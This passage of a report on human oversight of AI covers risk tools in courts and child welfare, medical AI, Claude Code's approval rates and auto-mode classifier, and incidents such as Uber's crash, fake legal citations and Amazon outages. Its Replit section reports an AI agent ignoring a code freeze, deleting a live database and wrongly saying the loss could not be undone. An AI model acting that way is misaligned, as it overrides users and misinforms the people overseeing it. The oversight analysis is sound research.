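To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. After the change, those just below the line were 13.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those just above it. The difference was already 6.1 points before the change, because judges treated the two risk levels differently and defendants just above the line more often had earlier felony convictions. That leaves 7.6 points for the recommendation. The new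 law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, which some judges had apparently been ignoring. Adjusting for this reduces the effect to 6.2 points, which is still large given that only 16 per cent of defendants just above the line were released without money bail.

Most judges already knew the risk level, so the recommendation told them little new about the defendant. Albright thinks it mainly protected them from criticism. Once the legislature had recommended leniency, it shared the blame for a release that went wrong. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that only lenient mistakes are visible. If a judge releases someone who commits another crime, people can blame her, but nobody can find out whether a defendant she kept in jail would have come back for trial. One man arrested in Kentucky in 2018 spent 83 days in jail because he couldn't pay $7,500.

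Here the recommendation protected the human decision-maker, whereas a moral crumple zone protects a system's designers by leaving the operator to take the blame. A reviewer may therefore accept a system's output because agreeing is safer for her career, whatever she thinks of the case.

### Overrides and racial gaps

In Kentucky, the recommendation raised release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants, according to Albright's 2024 draft. Black defendants had higher risk scores on average, so they would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely to get lenient bail even if judges had always followed the recommendation. In practice, they were 9.3 points less likely to get it. Before the change, judges had treated Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk about equally.

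One explanation, which the legal scholar Megan Stevenson gave to The Intercept (2020), is that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. Albright's draft points mostly to differences between judges instead. When her analysis allowed for each judge responding differently to the change, the additional racial gap shrank by 75 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often, by about 4 points for every 10-point increase in the Black share of their cases.

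The state's racial gap could therefore have widened even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike. Race may still have been a cause, since the judges in those counties may have been stricter because more of their defendants were Black. The racial results no longer appear in the abstract of the 2025 version, so they deserve less weight than the main finding.

### Sentencing in Virginia

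Judges may also override a score they believe. In 2002, Virginia introduced a statewide risk assessment for people convicted of certain felonies, which recommended alternatives to prison for some of them. In the 2019 version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac report that people with higher scores received longer sentences and people with lower scores shorter ones. But in the published version (2024), they found no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in imprisonment. Judges also relied on the tool less over time, according to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026).

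Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges tend to treat youth as a reason for mercy. *Virginia Judges, 1; Artificial Intelligence, 0*, published by Bacon's Rebellion, reports that judges were far more lenient towards young offenders than the algorithm suggested. Even so, The Washington Informer reports that defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison after courts adopted the tool, and their sentences rose by 12 per cent relative to older defendants' sentences.

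A judge who decides not to imprison a 19-year-old with a high risk score may agree that he is likely to reoffend but still think prison is wrong for him. Her override doesn't correct an error in the prediction, and calling it a mistake assumes that preventing crime is the only aim of a sentence. In simulations, strictly following the recommendations would have reduced imprisonment, but it would also have slightly increased reoffending and led to relatively longer sentences for young people. Whether the judges' discretion did good or harm depends on how one weighs these results.

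The racial effects in Virginia are also mixed. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. But Stevenson and Doleac found that the racial gap did not widen statewide, according to Bacon's Rebellion. Both findings can be true if judges already sentenced Black defendants more harshly before they had the scores.

### How often officials override

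Override rates vary so much between settings that no single figure describes how officials use algorithms. The Virginia and immigration results below come from *Risk Assessment as Policy*, an article on immigration detention. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes the study of the Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool widely used in the United States. The Kentucky figure is the estimate given above.

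| Decision | Recommendation | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Bail in Kentucky | Release without money bail | About 54% |
| Sentencing in Virginia | Diversion from prison | 57% |
| Sentencing in Virginia | No diversion | 27% |
| Bail with the Public Safety Assessment | All recommendations | 30% |
| US immigration detention | Detention | Almost none |

Only the last row supports a firm conclusion about errors. Officers at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) almost never released someone whom the tool recommended detaining, so either the tool rarely recommended detention wrongly or the officers left most of those errors uncorrected. *Risk Assessment as Policy* suggests that the officers may not have been independent enough to disagree. If so, they lacked what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, however well trained they were.

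Albright also cites a finding from ICE that release rates fell by half after the agency removed recommendations to release people. The agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not explain the whole drop. But if officers simply follow the tool, an agency can change its detention policy by changing the software, without announcing the change.

Overrides can also depend as much on the office as on the case. In *Overriding (In)justice*, an ethnography of pretrial officers, Riley (2024) traces their departures from risk assessments to personal, professional and organisational pressures. Court records do not usually include these pressures.

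### Telling good overrides from bad ones

Researchers can sometimes estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. If a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, a lenient judge will release some people whom a strict judge would have detained. How those people behave after release provides evidence about the strict judge's decisions.

*Man and machine* describes a 2025 study of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm. These judges seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. They were significantly less likely to release defendants who had aggravating circumstances or faced a charge of violence against an adult. Giving a model such details made it better at predicting the successful judges' decisions but worse at predicting those of the others.

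This supports letting people act on facts outside the system's inputs, but only some people use those facts well. A court that gives every judge the same discretion will get both good and bad overrides. It could instead show judges their own results, though 62 judges are too few to establish what distinguishes those who override well.

### A faulty score in child welfare

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, provides better evidence because researchers knew when the tool was wrong. Its child welfare hotline uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to score the risk to a child reported by a caller. Hotline staff see the score and decide whether to send an investigator. A technical fault sometimes gave the tool wrong inputs, so staff saw a higher or lower score than it should have produced.

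De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff saw on screen. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score shown was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Their decisions had changed after the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it.

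This result is much better than that of the heart-sound experiment, where participants abandoned their own correct answers. Hotline staff had more information. They knew what the caller had alleged and could consult the family's records, so they could doubt a score without needing to know how the tool worked. They were also experienced at making these decisions without the tool.

The study measures only mistakes in calculating the score. A correctly calculated score can still be low for a child in danger, and staff may be worse at noticing that because the records would seem consistent with the score. But people can evidently catch many of a tool's errors in real work when a fault makes its output inconsistent with the facts they have. If the county had automated the decision, those errors would have directly affected which families it investigated.

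### Colonoscopists who worked without the AI again

Deskilling is hard to study because it takes time, and most experiments last an hour or two. As Sánchez describes it, Budzyń and colleagues instead used clinical records in a 2025 study of four Polish centres where AI had begun marking suspicious growths on screen during colonoscopies. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

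The researchers included only examinations done without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Sánchez cautions that the study was not randomised, so seasonal variation, a longer-term trend or a change in the patients could explain the drop. The last is a particular concern because, once the AI was available, some patients had it and others did not. If doctors used it for the patients most likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find, and the rate would have fallen even if the doctors were just as skilled as before. The researchers adjusted for several factors and still found a drop, but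 they could adjust only for what they had recorded. Three months is also too short to tell whether a loss of skill would last.

Even a real loss would not settle whether to use the AI. Sánchez cites two randomised trials in which similar tools raised detection by about 9 and 14 points, although much of the larger gain came from small growths and neither trial measured cancer. Suppose detection rises 9 points when the AI is on, but doctors who use it detect 6 points less when it is off. Overall detection rises if they use it in more than 40 per cent of examinations (6 ÷ (9 + 6)). A hospital that always uses it might accept the loss, but its doctors would be less able to take over when it fails or to notice a growth it doesn't mark.

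#### A failure that individual doctors missed

Clinical records can also reveal problems nobody noticed at the bedside. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone independently evaluated it. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms.

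A doctor who dismissed nearly every alert would usually have been right, despite an alarming override rate. Researchers found the missed cases only when they compared the alerts with later diagnoses over thousands of hospital stays, the kind of pooled monitoring that Schlicker and colleagues suggest.

### Customer support and the measure of productivity

The best-known evidence from other workplaces is about output. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't have it yet.

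With the assistant, agents resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average, and the less experienced and less skilled agents resolved about 30 per cent more. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work declined slightly. When the assistant was temporarily unavailable, agents who had used it still did better than they had before using it, which suggests that they had learned from it. The colonoscopy result was the opposite, perhaps because the experienced doctors already had skills that could decline, whereas novice agents were still learning.

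The result is good evidence that AI can help novices do a job, but not that novices can oversee the AI. If most suggestions are good, a novice will resolve more problems by sending them all unread. Measuring productivity may discourage checking. Suppose an agent resolves two problems an hour alone and 2.6 with the assistant, or one every 23 minutes. If she spends two more minutes checking each reply, she resolves 2.4, and her gain falls from 30 to 20 per cent. Her manager will see the slower work, but may never learn that she stopped a wrong refund policy from reaching a customer.

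The researchers measured quality by outcomes such as resolved problems and customer satisfaction. Those are sensible measures of service, but a customer can be satisfied with false advice. To test oversight, the company would need to know which suggestions were wrong and how many of those its agents sent.

### Approving an AI agent's commands

Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until recently, it asked for permission by default before each edit or command. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August, the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

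Anthropic takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, but the percentages alone don't establish it. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of requests. Users may also have rejected harmless commands because they wanted the work done differently, so the 3 per cent they rejected may include few dangerous ones.

The August post also reports that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code showed them before it started work. They were evidently willing to disagree when asked once per task what they wanted. Many people also find a plan easier to judge than a line of code.

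Many users have also stopped the permission requests. By June 2026, almost half had written rules that let certain commands through automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether. The approval rate leaves out the commands these users never saw. A company that counts its staff as humans in the loop because the software asks for permission should check whether they have turned those requests off.

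#### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Interruptions rose with experience from about 5 to 9 per cent of the agent's turns.

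Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. In the terms used here, people move from in the loop to on the loop. Trust may not be the only reason for the change. Anthropic acknowledges in its study (The Greek Courier, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026) that some users may just have changed default settings that never suited them. People who distrusted the agent may also have given up long before their 750th session, leaving the more trusting ones in the figures.

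More interruptions don't necessarily mean better oversight. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one when asked, so she has less need to interrupt. About a third of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, but 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Among developers using Anthropic's models through its API, people were involved in 87 per cent of the agent's actions on simple tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. There was therefore less human oversight on tasks where it would be harder to foresee what the agent might do.

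#### Whether expertise helps

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines which users get good results from a coding agent. An AI model rated how well each user understood the task, based on transcripts of about 400,000 sessions. Success counted as verified if there was hard evidence that the user had achieved their aim, such as passing tests.

| | Novices | More expert users |
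|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (highest level) |
| Gave up without any code after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels. Knowing the subject seemed to matter more than being a programmer. People in software jobs had verified success in 34 per cent of sessions that produced code, and everyone else in 29 per cent. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert at a scripting task because she knows which rules the script must follow and spots the case it gets wrong.

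The link between expertise and success is partly built into the method. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected the agent rather than the agent correcting the user, so a session in which those corrections worked would look both expert and successful. Anthropic compared similar tasks, but it cannot see what happened to the code afterwards, so success in this study is a better measure of how well users steer an agent than of how well they catch its dangerous mistakes.

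### A test with one dangerous command

Anthropic tested that more directly before changing the default to *auto mode*, in which an AI classifier decides whether each risky action may go ahead. According to the August post, the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour was being measured. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran.

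The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), and auto mode blocked 937 (89 per cent). The remaining figures follow from Anthropic's count of the commands that only the testers or only auto mode stopped.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

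Adding the testers' decisions to auto mode's would have stopped only six more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. If the testers' misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed. They caught fewer, perhaps because some of those commands also looked harmless to the testers.

The testers also did worse in long sessions, stopping about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This decline is what one would expect from approval fatigue and from Brandwine's argument against repeated approvals. Some of it could have another cause, since testers who click through requests quickly may be more likely to reach the fiftieth.

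Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, used this result to justify changing the default for most individual and team subscribers from 14 August. An agent that stops less often is also more attractive to customers. The company reports that business users in auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes. The numbers come from its own announcement, so an independent replication would be valuable.

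The design also makes the size of the gap uncertain. Testers had no code of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm, so programmers at work may be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and a programmer with a deadline may pay less attention. If the planted commands resembled those that Anthropic had built the classifier to block, auto mode had an advantage. The comparison counts only dangerous commands, so it cannot show how many harmless ones either side would have stopped.

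According to the March post, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless actions when tested on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. It also missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. That is still far better than the testers did, though they were given different commands.

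Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the test, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. It is also limited because a model graded the harm and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions.

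#### What the classifier could not know

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The classifier has to infer intentions that the user could state directly. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes may not want it to overwrite the history of those changes.

People are therefore still useful for questions about their own intentions, even if they are bad at screening hundreds of commands. Auto mode makes some use of this by letting the agent ask the user after a block, and by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The test did not measure how well people answer these rarer requests, but users reject 39 per cent of plans, which suggests they may pay more attention to them.

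Anthropic still recommends more human review where mistakes could do serious harm. Its March post concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and its August post still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice relies on reviewers being more careful than the testers were. A company could check this by planting a harmless imitation of a dangerous command among the requests its own staff review.

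## Cases in which the person supervising mattered

Approval rates and override counts leave out what a reviewer knew and how long she had to decide. Accident reports and court papers often include both, so they can show how oversight failed or worked in a particular case.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was a human on the loop, employed by Uber to watch the road from the driver's seat and take over in an emergency.

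In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, ruled out Vasquez's licence, experience and knowledge of the system as factors in the crash. Uber's training took at least three weeks and included a written test, a driving test and a closed course with motorised pedestrian dummies. She had since completed the test route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in late 2017.

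On the night of the crash she was streaming a television show on her phone. Video from inside the car shows that she was looking down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again one second before it.

The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then wait one second before braking, in case of a false alarm, and to rely on the driver. But no alert sounded until 0.2 seconds before impact.

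Vasquez therefore had to notice the danger by herself. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

Uber had also removed safeguards that might have helped. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two. Uber also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking when its system was running, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its braking avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

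Uber had reason to know that its drivers were using their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone rule, fired nine and retrained the rest. Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, left Volvo's automatic braking on and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. Any of these changes might have saved Herzberg. Vasquez already knew to look for jaywalkers, so more training on them probably would not have helped.

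In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, The Independent reported. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her position to respond instantly. But she would have had a few seconds to react if she had been watching, so she only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor. It also considered such distraction typical of people who monitor automation, so Uber should have planned for it.

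### Lawyers who did not check their citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI made up, usually citations to nonexistent cases. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal technology vendor Vaquill (2026).

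That count is not limited to lawyers whom courts have punished. Of the 50 newest entries in early May 2026, 28 concerned people representing themselves and 18 concerned lawyers. Many ended with a warning. Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged, and he cannot include fake citations that nobody noticed. The count may also have grown partly because judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for fake citations.

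A few entries involve people whose job was to judge the lawyers' arguments. In a Georgia case, the database lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI, and the state's Supreme Court threw out the trial court's order. A court in Quebec annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

Lawyers at leading firms make the same mistake. On 9 April 2026, the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case. The motion contained several inaccurate citations and misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code, according to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads the firm's restructuring practice, apologised to the judge nine days later. 9fin reported that the corrections covered six filings.

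Sullivan & Cromwell's letter, quoted by Legal IT Insider, said the firm already had "comprehensive policies and training requirements" on AI. Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reported that Dietderich said the firm had not followed its protocols. PYMNTS reported that a second review inside the firm also missed the fake citations.

These lawyers had the expertise to judge the motion and full authority to correct it before filing. They may have been short of time, since it was an emergency motion, but checking whether a case exists takes minutes and doesn't require a senior lawyer. The outcome would have been different if one person had looked up every citation. Having two reviewers may even have made that check less likely, if each assumed the other had done it.

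The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors. Its lawyers had a good reason to look for mistakes, as an opponent does in the debate experiments described earlier. A firm could get similar scrutiny by asking its second reviewer to find errors instead of confirming that the document is ready. Relying on the other side would be unwise, because some opponents won't check and people representing themselves may not know how.

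Knowing that AI invents citations is evidently not enough to make a lawyer check them either. Steven Feldman, a solo lawyer in New York, filed documents with nonexistent cases or misattributed quotations three times. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* reports that the judge entered a default judgment against his client, which lost the trademark case without a decision on its merits. Courts and professional bodies can discipline a lawyer who doesn't check, but here much of the harm fell on the company that had hired him.

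### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a platform where users describe what they want and an AI agent writes the software. On the ninth day, the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) called Lemkin a technology entrepreneur and software engineer. Other reports describe him as an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, and he does not appear to have been a professional programmer. He became the agent's operator by his own choice.

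Lemkin thought he was in the loop, but the agent could act without his approval. He had told it not to change any code without permission and had declared a freeze on all changes, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The freeze did not stop the agent from running commands, and he found out only when he came back to the project.

Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin had already complained of unauthorised changes, overwritten code and made-up data, yet still seemed positive about Replit at the end of the eighth day. In a post quoted by Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, he described getting up early, excited to use it again, "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". This fits Peter Greene's worry about enthusiasts, because Lemkin kept using Replit after noticing the fault that later led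 to the loss of his database.

After the deletion, Lemkin asked the agent how bad the failure was. It told him that it could not undo the deletion, and he seems to have believed it. Replit's quick-start guide would have been a better source than the system that had failed. The Stack points out that the guide described a rollback feature that reverses database changes. Replit did recover his data, according to Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

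An experienced programmer would probably have kept the agent away from live data and made a separate backup. But Replit could also have prevented the loss, whatever the user's experience, by having the agent work on a database separate from the live one. After the incident, its chief executive apologised and the company introduced that separation, which is more dependable than expecting each new customer to learn about databases first.

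### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. News outlets reported that the company responded by requiring a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes made by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon says there is no such requirement.

The reports came from an internal briefing note. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the note described a "trend of incidents" with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* presented the sign-off rule as part of the same note. In *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Roytburg (2026) recounts that the Financial Times saw two versions of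 a document for the meeting, and that the reference to generative AI had been removed from the later one. She also cites CNBC's report that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, planned to add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the site.

Amazon gives a different account on its corporate website, saying that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, it says, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames its own systems for letting the engineer's error spread so far. It also says reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI are false, and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

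Both accounts could be accurate if the note described a plan that Amazon dropped, or a wider review rule that did not single out AI. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports a temporary tightening of some kind. Amazon uses AI heavily and has an interest in playing down AI's role, but the newspapers relied on documents that staff were still editing. Without a settled rule or before-and-after figures, the episode provides no evidence on whether senior review prevents outages.

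The case is still a useful test of how such a rule would work. By Amazon's account, the overseer was the engineer who asked the AI for advice. The engineer could have ignored the advice but presumably did not know the wiki was out of date. Someone who opens an old wiki page may notice its date or a reference to a system that no longer exists, but an AI's summary can leave out both.

A senior engineer might have known the current procedure and caught the mistake. But a rule about AI-assisted changes could easily fail to cover this one, because the AI gave advice and wrote no code. If the rule covered every change for which someone had consulted an AI, senior engineers would have many to approve, and Amazon's Eric Brandwine expects people to get worse at approving changes with repetition. Amazon has also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October 2025, so it may have fewer experienced people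 to review changes. Correcting the wiki and limiting how much damage one change can do would help even when the reviewer misses the error.

### A successful refusal, and how the cases compare

In July 2026, an open-source maintainer rejected malicious code from an AI agent during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The code could not enter the software project without the maintainer's approval.

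People seldom report successes like this one. If Sullivan & Cromwell's second reviewer had found the fake citations before the firm filed its motion, there would have been no apology to report. The NTSB does not investigate when a safety driver brakes in time, and Uber's drivers said they routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians. The four failures and one success described here show how oversight can fail or work, but they can't be used to estimate how often either happens.

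| Case | Overseer | Power to intervene | Why oversight failed or worked | What could have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Trained, employed safety driver | Could brake or steer, with 2–4 seconds to react | She was watching her phone | A second person, an attention alarm or Volvo's braking |
| Sullivan & Cromwell | Lawyers and a second reviewer | Could correct the motion before filing it | The firm did not properly check the citations | Looking up each citation |
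| Replit | Entrepreneur who chose the tool | Could give instructions, but they did not bind the agent | The agent could change live data without him | A separate live database |
| Amazon, by its own account | Engineer using an AI tool | Could ignore the advice | The advice came from an outdated wiki | Checking the source, or limits on the damage from one change |
| AI Security Institute test | Open-source maintainer | Could refuse the code | The maintainer rejected it | Approving the code without checking it |

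Of the four failures, only Lemkin's clearly involved someone who may have lacked the professional knowledge for the task. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, Vasquez's problem was self-control, Lemkin lacked causal power as well as knowledge, and the Amazon engineer lacked epistemic access on one point. The lawyers could have looked up everything they needed to know.

Expertise still matters, but failures caused by ignorance are the hardest to document because the person involved may never notice them. An office worker who acts on wrong legal advice from a chatbot has no opposing firm to check her citations, and no agency will investigate if she gives up a claim she could have won.

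## What the law requires of the person in the loop

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight of any law described here, and the main ones apply to high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can count as high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring or credit scoring. The Act divides oversight between the provider, which builds the system, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it under its own authority.

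The Act requires the human in the loop to be competent but sets no standard for competence. Critics often complain that it doesn't settle who that person is or what she has to know, and they are partly right. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, writes that nobody says exactly who the person is or how to enforce the requirement to have one.

### What the overseer must be able to do

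Article 14 mainly binds the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must also deliver the system so that overseers can do five things. The left-hand column summarises the list in the European Commission's *Article 14*, and the right-hand column applies it to the head-scan tool from earlier.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for a radiologist |
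|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows the tool is less accurate on the new scanner, and would notice a run of missed bleeds |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She remembers that "no bleed" on the screen may make her look less carefully |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows how likely a bleed is when the tool gives a score of 0.3 |
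| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can send a patient for treatment although the tool cleared the scan |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She can switch the tool off, and every scan goes back into the ordinary queue |

The first three abilities are forms of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and the last two are forms of causal power. The list barely covers their other two conditions, self-control and fitting intentions, so a radiologist could have all five abilities and still miss a bleed because she is exhausted or rushing to finish.

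The provider only has to *enable* these abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". If the maker of the scan tool supplies error rates for each type of scanner and a button that cancels alerts, it may have met this requirement even if nobody at the hospital reads the error rates.

The requirement on automation bias is the weakest of the five because it concerns only awareness of the bias. In the Pakistani trial described earlier, doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still followed planted errors. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI. Bauer considers this the failure that Article 14 anticipates but cannot prevent. The study predates the Act, so it cannot show how clinicians would perform under the new rules, but reminding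 them of the bias seems unlikely to remove it.

Article 14 also does not specify whether the overseer must be in the loop or on the loop. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The Act therefore does not require a person to approve every high-risk decision, although people often describe it that way.

#### Two people for a face match

The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Here at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

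The second person helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 1 per cent of them (0.1 × 0.1). If both trust the system in the same cases, they will still confirm 10 per cent. Checking separately makes their mistakes less likely to overlap, but both reviewers see the same two faces and know that the system has matched them, so they may still make the same mistakes.

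The two-person rule does not apply to police, migration, border control or asylum work where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match can do some of its worst harm in police work, as in the Detroit arrest that Green describes. The European Commission's *Article 26* still prohibits police from making a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the output of a system that identifies people from recordings.

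### Whom the deployer must choose

The Act's main requirement about overseers is in Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

Each of these four words could decide a case. A hospital that ignores its radiologist's rejections has not given her authority. If it makes her review 400 scans in a shift, it has arguably not given her the necessary support, though the Act does not define "support" or set a maximum workload. Vasquez, the driver in Uber's test car, had training and could brake, so Uber's compliance with a similar rule would have depended largely on whether a driver working alone without an attention alarm had enough support.

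The Act does not specify whether "competence" means domain expertise, AI literacy or both, and it sets no exam, licence or minimum hours of training. The deployer also remains free to organise its own staff when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. A hospital might therefore appoint a senior radiologist or a safety officer who cannot read a scan.

There is a good reason for leaving this open, because the same article covers tools that rank job applicants, score borrowers and help to diagnose patients, and no single exam could establish that someone is fit to oversee all of them. In medicine, other laws already require a licence. But the deployer judges whether its own overseer is competent, and a cheaper overseer saves it money. An authority could still find after an accident that the overseer had not been competent, so the requirement has some force, but it gives a conscientious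 hospital very little help in choosing someone beforehand.

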